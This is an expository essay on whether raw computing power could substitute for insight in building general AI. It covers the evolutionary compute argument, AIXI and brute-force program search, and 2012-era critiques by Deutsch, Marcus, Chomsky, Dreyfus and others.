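Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noticed that people were using the same facts for two different arguments. The first is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be very hard, so clever engineers will probably find the ideas needed to solve it. The second is that engineers could run evolution itself on a computer, by varying a population of programs, keeping the best and repeating. Only the second argument would let computing power replace insight, and it needs the extra premise that computers will soon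 be fast enough to do in a few years what natural selection did in a billion.

### How much luck did evolution need?

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show this, because anybody able to wonder about the odds must live on a planet where it happened. That would be true even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence. In the same way, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that every ticket won, whatever the odds were. This is called the *observation selection effect*. If intelligence really is that rare, a computer that reran Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce it, and the search would have to cover an absurdly large number of planets.

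Shulman and Bostrom's reply depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, a question philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the options with a coin toss. God makes ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how the coin landed.

According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This favours tails by a hundred to one before you look at the room number, so the two effects cancel out.

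Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption nearly removes the problem, because a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. But the assumption is so strong that even if the biological evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts it should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easy to evolve. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the assumption.

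Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, evidence is useful only if our own existence did not guarantee it. Octopuses, for example, have memory and use tools, though the last ancestor they shared with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows also evolved their intelligence separately, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. We could have evolved without either animal, so the evolution of such abilities from a wormlike ancestor was probably not a fluke.

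The timing of human evolution also gives some evidence. Suppose intelligence requires several *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a given time grows as that time to the power n, so most successes come near the end of the habitable period. Humans appeared when about 80 per cent of the Earth's habitable period had passed. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, though three or four would fit the timing well enough.

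Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without defeating it. That seems right for intelligence in general, but the evidence is thinner for abstract thought, because no other species has independently reached the human level. This may be because the first species to get there takes over before a second can. But Shulman's slides on the subject include the possibility that human intelligence was a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. The timing model allows at most one hard step since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but one would be enough to ruin the experiment.

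### The cost of rerunning evolution

Suppose that luck was not a problem. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate every nervous system that natural selection had to work with. There are about 10^19 insects alive at a time. Giving each of them a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons makes 10^24, and another factor of ten covers all other animals:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons × 10 = 10^25 neurons

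A very coarse model, which treats groups of neurons as units, might need only 1 FLOP/s per neuron, while a very detailed one needs about 10^10. Nervous systems have been evolving for roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom express the result as the speed a computer would need to finish in a year, and give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the calculation above, but the lower end should be 10^34, a thousand times higher, based on their own inputs. Bostrom used the same range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The fastest computer when they wrote was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s. At the rate they assumed, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century of progress would multiply that by 10^15, to 10^31 FLOP/s. This only just reaches the low figure they printed and falls short of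 the corrected one.

In the online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), run by Katja Grace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a successful rerun might be worth $500 billion. Spending all of that on supercomputers for a year would have bought between one part in 10^10 and one part in 10^20 of the computing power needed.

Companies seldom publish how much compute they use to train AI systems, but outsiders estimate that the largest runs of 2025 used several times 10^26 FLOP. Even if we round that up to 10^27, rerunning evolution would take at least 300 trillion times as much. Ajeya Cotra, who used evolution as an upper limit in a 2020 forecast of AI progress, estimated that it would take about 10^41 FLOP, which is near the bottom of the range and leaves a similar gap.

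Simulating the animals' surroundings would also take computing power. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted only neurons, when a creature also needs a complex world to live in, and that the error could be many orders of magnitude. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of that post suggested that very long runs of fairly simple games might replace a detailed physical world. Shulman and Bostrom had similarly thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but designing one would require knowing which environments reward abstract reasoning.

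But evolution was an extremely wasteful way to make minds. It selected for immune systems and fast maturation as well as intelligence. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it got stuck on designs that an engineer would have abandoned. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste could reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they knew of no good way to choose between those numbers.

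That makes the estimate almost useless for forecasting. With the largest saving and the simplest neuron model, the search takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a laptop doing a trillion operations a second could finish overnight. With the smallest saving and the most detailed neuron model, it takes 3 × 10^46, far more than the largest training runs. The low figure cannot be right for any search that people knew how to set up in 2012, or someone would have done it by accident. So the answer depends almost entirely on how cleverly engineers set up the search, which takes the kind of insight that computing power was supposed to replace.

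### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The mathematical argument doesn't need any biology. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, proposed a way to predict any sequence of data. Consider every possible computer program, and throw out those whose output disagrees with the data so far. Let the rest vote on what comes next, and give each program a weight that depends on its length in bits:

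weight of a program = 2^(−length)

A program's weight is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every additional bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more than complicated ones. Suppose the data are 01 repeated fifty times. A program that repeats 01 forever might be 20 bits long, while one that prints 01 fifty times and then only ones might be 35 bits long. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2^15, or about 33,000, times the weight, so Solomonoff's method assigns a high probability to the next digit being 0.

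Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, extended this from prediction to action. His ideal agent, *AIXI*, receives observations and rewards and chooses what to do. It treats each program that fits its past as a possible account of how the world works. It considers every plan up to some number of steps ahead, including what it would do after each possible observation, and scores the plan like this:

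value of a plan = the sum, over all programs that fit the past, of 2^(−length) × the reward the plan would earn if that program described the world

It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

The prediction method behind AIXI learns very quickly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) sets out a proof, adapted from Hutter, that the method's total expected squared error is at most 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If a 1,000-bit program describes the environment, this total is at most about 693, however long the agent keeps predicting. The agent would find and use rules that hold beyond its examples, which is what abstract thought means here, without anyone telling it anything about thinking.

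No computer can run AIXI. To find out which programs fit the data, AIXI has to run all of them. Some will run forever without producing the next digit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every such program in advance. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print something on the next one. A computer can therefore get closer and closer to the correct weights, but in general it cannot determine how close it is. According to *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010), Hutter called AIXI computationally intractable but recommended it as a "gold standard" for research.

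Hutter also described a version that limits each program's length and running time. This makes the work finite, so compute is sufficient in principle if "unlimited" means any finite amount, however large. But each decision then takes roughly as many steps as the time limit multiplied by 2 to the power of the maximum length, and this second factor quickly becomes impractically large.

### A version that ran

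Veness and colleagues built what *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) calls the first practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to carry out.

One was planning. With four actions and eight possible observations, each step can go 32 ways, so ten steps can go about 10^15 ways and twenty steps about 10^30. Their program simulated a sample of possible futures and spent more time on the promising ones. This technique, *Monte Carlo tree search*, was already popular in programs that played Go.

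The other was learning. In place of all programs, they used only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Each rule is a small decision tree. If the rules may look back eight bits, there are about 2 × 10^45 trees, but a method called *context tree weighting* computes the exact weighted vote of all of them by updating just nine places in a single tree for each new bit. Computing the vote one tree at a time would take an impossibly large computer, so this is a good example of an insight replacing computing power.

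The program learned to play several small games without being told the rules. These included mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the board. It played some of the simpler games nearly as well as possible, but was far from expert at Pac-Man. Veness and colleagues called the results "encouraging", which seems fair, because the same program learned all of these games and it had been unclear whether the theory of AIXI could lead to anything that worked.

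The approximation also fell far short of AIXI, because restricting the rules gave up most of what made the theory impressive. Take a sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else. A short program can generate it, so Solomonoff's method would learn it, but no rule that looks only at the last eight bits, or even the last hundred, can predict where the next large prime will be. The 2022 paper extended the approximation so that people could supply background knowledge more easily. That progress came from giving the agent more knowledge, rather than from the extra computing power that a believer in pure search would have relied on.

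### Why trying every program fails

There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs. It is very generous to assume that a computer could write, run and test 10^18 programs every second, since a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s would have only one operation for each program.

| Length of program | Number of candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | about a second |
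| 85 bits | 3.9 × 10^25 | a little over a year |
| 118 bits | 3.3 × 10^35 | about 10 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10^301 | more than 10^275 years |

A computer a million times faster would get only 20 bits further. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were such a computer, running since the Big Bang, together they would have reached 384 bits. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or about two lines of text. Kurzweil's estimate of 25 million bytes for the brain's design is equal to 200 million bits.

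These numbers assume that only one program can think. If many can, the search ends sooner, depending on the share of candidates that work. Nobody knows that share, but it would have to be around one in 10^26 or higher for this imaginary machine to expect a success within a few years.

Some big search problems can still be solved, though. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list. The number of possible routes grows even faster than 2^n, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible. They could avoid checking every route because nearby cities usually belong next to each other on the route, a good route can be improved a little at a time, and geometry can rule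 out huge numbers of bad routes together.

In these terms, an insight is anything that narrows the search. A fact that rules out half the candidates saves one bit, exactly as much as doubling the computing power. So compute can replace insight, but very inefficiently, since a billion times more compute saves only about 30 bits. If an idea fixes 940 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the imaginary computer can try every possibility for the other 60 in about a second.

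Feedback on partial success can help even more. The thief guessing a ten-digit lock code would need at most a hundred tries, instead of up to ten billion, if the lock clicked whenever one digit was right. Evolution had similar feedback, because an animal with a slightly better eye or memory tends to leave more offspring, and it could hardly have managed without it. Eric Baum estimated, according to Shulman and Bostrom, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each had tested one random design, there would have been enough trials to search only the designs of up to about 100 to 133 bits. Neural network training also relies on feedback from each example. Feedback helps less when a half-right answer works no better than a wrong one, which may be the case for some discoveries that people make by abstract thought.

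## What did the critics think was missing?

In October 2012 David Deutsch argued in *Aeon* that faster computers would not produce a thinking machine, because nobody knew what sort of program creates explanations. He was sure that such a program exists, since computation is universal. He compared trying to build an AGI before knowing how one would think to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough", a line a blogger quoted in *Aeon Magazine* (2014). Making a tower taller brings it no closer to flying, and if creating explanations is like flying, a program that recognises more words or wins more games of chess is no closer to creating them.

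### Programs that create explanations

The comparison illustrates Deutsch's view, but his argument for it starts from how programmers normally work. They decide what outputs would be correct, then write a program that produces them. For a program that converts temperatures, they can write down the right answers in advance (20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit) and check the program against them.

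Now suppose the programmers want a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. If they could list the acceptable explanations, they would already have made the discovery. Deutsch concluded that programmers have to know what kind of process creates explanations, because they can't define an AGI by its outputs. He thought they lacked this knowledge.

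He expected artificial evolution to fail for a similar reason, because it needs a judge to pick the better candidates. Judging a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, takes the same ability the machine is being tested for, so nobody could automate the judging without already having an AGI.

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed these passages in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, and one objected that people can often say what would count as a good answer without knowing the answer. A programmer can ask for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633, without knowing that they are 89 and 97. In the same way, a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out what each implies and compare the results with the astronomical data, without needing a human judge.

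This answers the argument about specifications, but it doesn't provide a method. Another participant compared it to proposing at a conference a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. The test is also weaker than it looks, because the hypothesis that dark matter is whatever makes the telescope readings come out as they do agrees with all the data and explains nothing. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch had said that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. People can often recognise this quality, but nobody had written a program that measures it.

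Deutsch blamed the lack of progress on what he saw as AI researchers' mistaken belief in induction, the idea that people get theories by extrapolating from repeated experience. As a counterexample, he said he had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, but was not surprised when years started to begin with 20, because he knew how calendars number the years. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought people form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

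The calendar example is unfair to induction. As one reader replied, a learner that had seen every year from 1900 to 1999 could work out that a 9 turns into a 0 and the next digit goes up by one. Solomonoff's method would probably get this right too, since a program that counts is shorter than one that counts but keeps the first two digits fixed. Several readers complained that Deutsch had attacked induction at length without mentioning Solomonoff. In another LessWrong discussion, *Creative blocks*, a reader agreed with Deutsch that an AGI must choose among all possible explanations, whereas existing programs only adjusted the numbers in a few explanations supplied by programmers. The reader thought most people on the forum already believed this.

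But Solomonoff's method can't run on a real computer, and Popper's isn't a program either. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a reply to Deutsch by a blogger who liked much of his essay, points out that a follower of Popper still has to decide which hypotheses to try, and there may be infinitely many. One of Deutsch's critics on LessWrong wrote that creativity is just search. Someone answered that this was correct but no more helpful than saying dark matter is just physics. Both sides lacked a way to come up with good guesses quickly.

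So Deutsch was right that something important was missing, but he gave less reason to think that philosophers would have to supply it. Natural selection took about a billion years to produce people who can explain things, but it did so without philosophy.

He was more hopeful than the skyscraper comparison suggests. He argued that apes can't create explanations, so whatever lets humans do so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone had ever had. A LessWrong reader objected that thinking might need four ingredients, three of which chimpanzees already have. Even if the fourth were small, an engineer starting from nothing would have to build all four.

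### Goertzel's more ordinary reasons

Ben Goertzel answered Deutsch the same month in "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". He was trying to build an AGI himself by combining several kinds of AI program in one system, and he thought the obstacles were more ordinary than a failure of philosophy, the main one being weak hardware. Researchers learn by trying things, and slow computers let them try fewer designs and only on a small scale. Moravec had made a similar argument about robots. Both thought that researchers still needed ideas, and that more computing power would help them find those ideas sooner.

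Goertzel's second reason was that companies and governments funded narrow AI, which had customers, and gave very little to people who wanted to build a general thinking machine.

Goertzel's remaining reason was that the components are hard to fit together. Suppose one team writes a vision program, which reports that an object is a cup with a probability of 92 per cent, and another writes a reasoning program that accepts only statements that are true or false. Someone has to decide how the reasoning program should handle the 8 per cent chance that the object isn't a cup. If it turns out to be a vase, the reasoning program should be able to make the vision program check again, but neither team has provided for that. The parts of a brain evolved together and don't have this problem. Goertzel wanted components that could help each other when one got stuck, and he expected this to take a lot of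 experimenting.

Goertzel also conceded that there was a conceptual gap. The integration problem is arguably part of it, because with a good theory of how the parts of a mind cooperate, engineers would know what to build and need fewer experiments. Goertzel and Deutsch therefore agreed that ideas were missing, but Deutsch expected the missing idea to come from thinking about knowledge, while Goertzel expected researchers to find what they needed by building things, provided they had fast enough machines.

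Goertzel's explanation is hard to test, because anyone whose project hasn't worked yet can say that it needs more money and a bigger computer, and sometimes this is true. His strongest point is that almost nobody had made a serious, well-funded attempt. For much of the six decades of failure that Deutsch counted, most researchers had been working on other problems.

### A network that can't copy odd numbers

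The *New York Times* brought deep learning to a wide audience on 23 November 2012, when Markoff (2012) reported startling gains in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had produced some of these gains, told Markoff that the approach scaled beautifully and that the networks would get better if people kept making them bigger and faster. Two days later, Gary Marcus replied in *The New Yorker*. He thought the progress was real but covered only part of what an intelligent machine needs.

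*Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* listed what deep learning lacked, including a way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. A network can learn that spots and measles occur together, and can then predict either from the other. But painting spots on a healthy child doesn't cause measles, while curing a child's measles makes the spots go away. Someone who knows that the disease causes the spots can work out both results without having seen either. A network that has learned only how often the two occur together has no basis for predicting different results in the two cases.

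Marcus also wrote that the networks had no obvious way to perform logical inferences, and that they were far from combining their recognition of objects with knowledge of what those objects are for. A program may label a cup correctly in thousands of photographs and still be unable to predict that coffee will fall out if someone turns the cup over.

His most precise argument is older. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a network that learns to copy binary numbers, which consist only of ones and zeros. It has four input units and four output units, one for each digit, and every input connects to every output. The training examples are all even numbers:

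1010 → 1010  
0100 → 0100  
1110 → 1110  
0000 → 0000

Then it gets the odd number 1111. People who have seen those examples nearly always answer 1111. The network answers 1110.

The reason lies in the rule that adjusts the weights. After each example, the training procedure changes each connection by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error at the output × value of the input

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input is 0 in every training example. The update to each of that input's connections is multiplied by 0, so those connections never change. If the connection from the last input to the last output starts at a random value of 0.1, it is still 0.1 after a million examples.

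The correct answer for the last output has always been 0, so training has adjusted its other connections until it gives roughly 0 whatever the first three digits are. When the input is 1111, the last output receives about 0 from the first three inputs and 0.1 × 1 from the last, for a total of about 0.1, which rounds to 0.

The network has learned to copy the other three digits, but this doesn't help with the last one, because each output has its own connections and learns only from its own errors. Neither an extra layer of units in the middle nor more computing power fixes this. A computer a million times faster would show the network the same even numbers a million times more often, but would still multiply by 0 each time.

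Better data and a better design do help. With enough examples of odd numbers, the network learns to copy the last digit too. Alternatively, all four positions can share one connection strength, or weight, so that the network has one weight to learn instead of sixteen. It learns from the first three digits that this weight should be about 1, and because the last digit uses the same weight, it copies 1111 correctly. The image-recognition networks of 2012 already shared weights like this, so a network that had learned to detect an edge in one corner of a picture could detect it in any other. The shared-weight design takes less computing than the original network, but somebody had to think of it. Marcus could say that the designer had put the rule in by hand by deciding that every position should work in the same way.

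The network's answer is also defensible, because the even numbers fit the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" just as well as they fit "copy everything". People choose "copy everything" because they expect rules to be simple. The network lacks this preference for simple rules, which people bring to the task from elsewhere.

Marcus thought people have such preferences very early. In 1999 he and three colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of artificial sentences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The infants then heard new syllables, some in the old pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). Most infants paid attention longer to the different pattern. They could not have been remembering particular sounds, so Marcus concluded they had learned a rule that the first and third syllables are the same, whatever they are.

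Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman, who worked on neural networks, replied that a network could do this too. They first trained one to judge whether each syllable matched the one before, and then gave it the infants' task. Marcus answered that the feedback in the first stage came from a program that already applied the rule for "same", so the experimenters had supplied what was in dispute. His objection is reasonable, but infants must also get their idea of sameness from somewhere, and they may learn much of it from seven months of looking and listening.

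The copying example proves that computing power can't make up for every fault in a network's design. This fault may not matter much in practice, though, because a network that learns from millions of photographs or sentences will rarely have an input that is always 0. In 2012 nobody knew how many of the relations that people use would be like the last digit, missing from the data so that no amount of training on it could teach them.

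### Prediction or explanation?

Marcus wanted machines that worked better, while the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that a machine might work very well and still explain nothing. In May 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he criticised researchers who use statistics to imitate behaviour without trying to understand it. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, replied at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which quotes Chomsky's remark that the field "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Chomsky thought this idea of success was new in the history of science.

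Chomsky gave an example in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), an interview for *The Atlantic*. He imagined replacing the physics department with a camera that films what happens outside the window, and having the biggest and fastest computer look for statistical patterns in endless hours of video. Chomsky granted that the computer would predict what happens next outside the window far better than any physicist. But nobody would get the laws of motion from it. Galileo found his laws by ignoring most of what goes on outside windows and thinking about balls on frictionless planes, which don't exist.

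Chomsky also thought that a lot of data can mislead people who don't know what to look for. Around 1640, an experimenter dried and weighed some soil, planted a willow branch in it and added nothing but water. When the tree had grown, he dried the soil again and found that it weighed the same as before, so he concluded that water had turned into wood. He had measured carefully, but nobody yet knew that plants take in part of the air, and repeating the experiment with more willows would only have made him more confident in the wrong conclusion.

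Norvig sorted Chomsky's complaints into five claims, which MIT Media Lab (2015) lists in class slides. Chomsky held that engineering success is irrelevant to science and that accurate models of linguistic facts are "just butterfly collecting". He also held that nobody can understand statistical models, that these models get their results in the wrong way, and that they have been shown to be unable to learn language.

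Norvig agreed with Chomsky that engineering success isn't the goal of science. But he thought a program that works must be getting something right, so its success is evidence, though not proof, for the model behind it. He also thought science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky cared too little about the facts.

On understanding, Norvig replied that some things may not have a simple explanation. The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011) quotes him as saying that "nature's black box cannot necessarily be described by a simple model". His essay gives the example of the spelling rule "i before e except after c", which is short and easy to understand. But when Norvig counted letters in a huge collection of English text, he found that *ie* is more common than *ei* even after *c*, because of words like "society" and "science". A long table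 of letter frequencies predicts English spelling better than the rule does, and although the table doesn't explain much, there may be no better explanation to find.

The claim that statistics can't learn language could be partly tested. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, with the same words in reverse order. He argued that neither had ever occurred, so any statistical model would have to treat them alike, although every English speaker can tell them apart. Decades later the computer scientist Fernando Pereira built a model that sorts words into classes by what tends to follow them. "Green ideas" then resembles thousands of other adjective-noun pairs, even if nobody has used it before. After training on newspaper text, the model gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

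Chomsky's better examples concern structure. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", English speakers take "instinctively" to go with "swim", even though "fly" is nearer and would make more sense. Chomsky took this as evidence that people look for the most prominent verb in the sentence's structure, which is a harder computation than finding the nearest one. A model that uses only the previous word or two can't do this. Norvig answered that statistical models can be much more sophisticated than that, even if people seldom used the sophisticated ones. The example therefore counts against the simple models but doesn't rule out a better one.

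Chomsky also compared infants with apes. A human infant picks language out of the noise around it, while an ape that hears the same noise does not. He thought an ape can do roughly the same statistical analysis, and concluded that statistics can't explain the difference. But a chimpanzee's brain is only about a third the size of a person's, so the comparison doesn't show whether infants have a special mechanism for language or simply more brain to do the analysis with. The debate about computers was over a similar question.

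Much of the dispute was about the purpose of science. Suppose somebody trained a network with a billion weights and it could talk about anything. Norvig would have excellent evidence that statistics can capture language. Chomsky could reply that scientists still didn't understand the brain, and now they didn't understand the network either. Both could be right, because they wanted different things. The dispute didn't simply divide linguists from engineers, since in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, a linguist who had followed it largely shared Norvig's reaction.

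Unlike Chomsky, Deutsch thought that people would have to understand thinking before they could build a machine that does it. Chomsky did say of early AI that nobody gets to understand a system "by throwing a complicated machine at it", but he worried mainly that engineers might succeed without understanding. If they can, his criticism could be correct as a view of science and still give no reason to expect the machines to fail.

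### First steps

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, had been criticising AI since the 1960s. In "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012), he argued that AI researchers kept solving a small part of the problem and wrongly assuming that the rest would be more of the same. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had noticed this mistake in early work on machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

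Marcus ended his *New Yorker* article with a similar comparison, in which Hinton has built a better ladder but a ladder won't necessarily reach the moon. With Deutsch's skyscraper, that makes three critics within a year who described AI as an attempt to get into the sky by building or climbing. The comparison is useful against anyone who thinks that past progress guarantees success. It doesn't show that the route is blocked, because people can often tell a ladder from a rocket only afterwards. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane covered 120 feet on its first flight, and 66 years later people did land on the moon. (They went by rocket, admittedly, so Dreyfus could have used this example too.)

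Dreyfus thought that AI's first steps led nowhere because programs had no sense of what is relevant. Suppose a program knows 10,000 facts about a room, and someone moves a chair. The colour of the wallpaper stays the same, but the cup on the chair has moved too, and perhaps the door no longer opens. If the program has to check every fact, it will be slow. If it also has to check combinations of facts, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. To avoid this work, it needs rules about what is relevant, then more rules about when those rules apply, and so on. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the *frame problem*.

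A faster computer can check more facts, but a person doesn't seem to check them at all. Dreyfus thought this was because people have bodies, needs and skills. A tired person sees a chair as somewhere to sit, without considering the thousands of other facts about it. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could write down this background of bodies, needs and skills as a list of facts and rules.

The blog Conscious Entities has a more general version of the argument. To apply a rule, one first has to recognise the things it applies to. If recognition also works by rules, one has to recognise the things those rules apply to, and so on without end. The blogger concluded that recognition can't follow rules, and therefore that no algorithm can do it. A commenter suggested that each level of recognition could be more primitive than the one above, down to something built into the brain. The blogger thought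 that a structure like a neural network might well do this. That concedes most of the argument, since an ordinary computer can run a neural network.

Dreyfus's objection is similarly strong against the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers typed in facts and rules by hand. It is weaker against a neural network, whose weights can reflect what is relevant without anyone writing it down. Dreyfus had more sympathy for neural networks than for hand-written rules, but he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs.

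### The trophy and the suitcase

Arguments like these are hard to settle without an agreed test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed one that looks almost childishly easy. This is their best-known question:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?*

The answer is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes to the suitcase. The two versions differ by one word and have the same grammar, so a program can't find the answer by working out which noun is the subject. A program that ignores the last word, or can't interpret it, will give the same answer both times and get exactly half right.

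A person knows that a thing fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, so if it doesn't fit, either the thing is too big or the container is too small. The same rule applies to pianos in lifts and feet in shoes, so using it counts as abstract thought in the sense used here.

The test is named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 wrote about councillors who refused some demonstrators a permit because they "feared violence" or, in a second version, because they "advocated violence". "They" means the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Levesque and his colleagues wanted many such pairs, all easy for an ordinary reader. Each question has two possible answers, so a program that guesses has about one chance in a million of getting 20 out of 20 right.

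The difficult part was writing questions that a program couldn't answer by counting words. They gave examples of bad ones. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", "they" must mean the women, since pills can't be pregnant, so the rest of the sentence makes no difference. A subtler example is a racing car that overtakes a school bus because "it was going so fast". A program could search the web, find that "fast" appears near "racing car" more often than near "school bus", and answer correctly without considering what overtaking is.

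They thought the test improved on Turing's because a program can get through a conversation by making jokes and changing the subject, but can't answer a Winograd question that way. A Winograd question resembles Allen and Greaves's example of the tightrope walker, whose good balance nobody needs to mention, but it is much easier to mark.

The same year, Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng of the University of Texas at Dallas tried a statistical approach. They had students write 941 pairs of sentences of this type and trained a program on about 70 per cent of them, using clues such as web searches and typical sequences of events. On the remaining sentences, the program chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. However, many of the students' sentences were easier than the trophy question and allowed the shortcuts that Levesque and his colleagues had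 tried to exclude. The result also pointed to a weakness in the test, which relies on its designers to think of every shortcut in advance. A program with enough text may find some that they missed.

### One photograph

In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford University, wrote a blog post called "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away". It is about a photograph taken in a locker room in Texas. A man in a suit is weighing himself. Behind him, President Obama has put a foot on the scale, and the people watching are laughing.

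Most people get the joke in a second or two, and Karpathy tried to list what they have to work out first. Some of the people in the picture are reflections in mirrors, so there are fewer men in the room than there seem to be. The object under the man's feet is a scale, although it takes up very little of the picture, and people identify it partly from how he is standing on it. They also need a sense of the scene's depth to see that Obama's foot is on the scale and not just in front of it.

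The viewer also needs to know some physics, namely that a foot pressing on a scale makes the reading go up. The man has his back to Obama and can't see him doing this, so he believes that the scale shows only his own weight, and he is about to be surprised. The people around him can see both men, so they know what he doesn't, and they are laughing because they can imagine his reaction. The scene is even funnier because presidents don't usually behave like this.

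None of it is in the file that a computer receives. A picture of 1,000 by 700 points is a list of 2.1 million numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue, and only a tiny fraction of them represent the foot on the scale. Koch and Tononi had proposed a similar test four years earlier, but they were neuroscientists, whereas Karpathy worked in computer vision. He was discouraged by how far the field still had to go. Programs of the time could name some objects in a picture, which is roughly the first item on his list.

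Understanding the photograph requires almost everything the other critics said was missing. The viewer has to know what makes the reading rise, what a scale is for, which few details matter, and why the people are laughing. The photograph would make a poor test, though, because there is no agreed way to grade an explanation of a joke, and a program might produce a good one by luck or from a caption. Karpathy used it only to show other researchers how much they were leaving out.

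He didn't think more labelled photographs would be enough. He suspected that a computer would need years of continuous experience like a person's, a way to act on the world and see what happens, and a method of learning that he could barely imagine. Faster hardware would help a machine get through years of experience, but researchers would still have to find the learning method.

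## What did the neural networks of 2012 show?

While the critics were writing, a few laboratories were training neural networks that recognised pictures much better than earlier programs. Most of the ideas behind these networks were more than twenty years old, but the chips and the collections of pictures were new. The networks are therefore a good, though imperfect, test of whether slow computers had been the obstacle. Data had grown more plentiful along with computing power, and some researchers already gave the data most of the credit.

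### More data or better methods?

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the small problem of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Training examples didn't need to be labeled by hand, because almost any published sentence containing one of these words already shows the right choice. Yet researchers were still comparing their methods on a million words of text or less.

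Banko and Brill trained several methods on up to a billion words. All of them improved by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold, and the weakest method with a billion words beat the strongest with a million. Collecting more text might therefore improve a program more than inventing a new method would. But each further improvement of the same size would take ten times as much text, and most tasks don't come with the correct answers already supplied.

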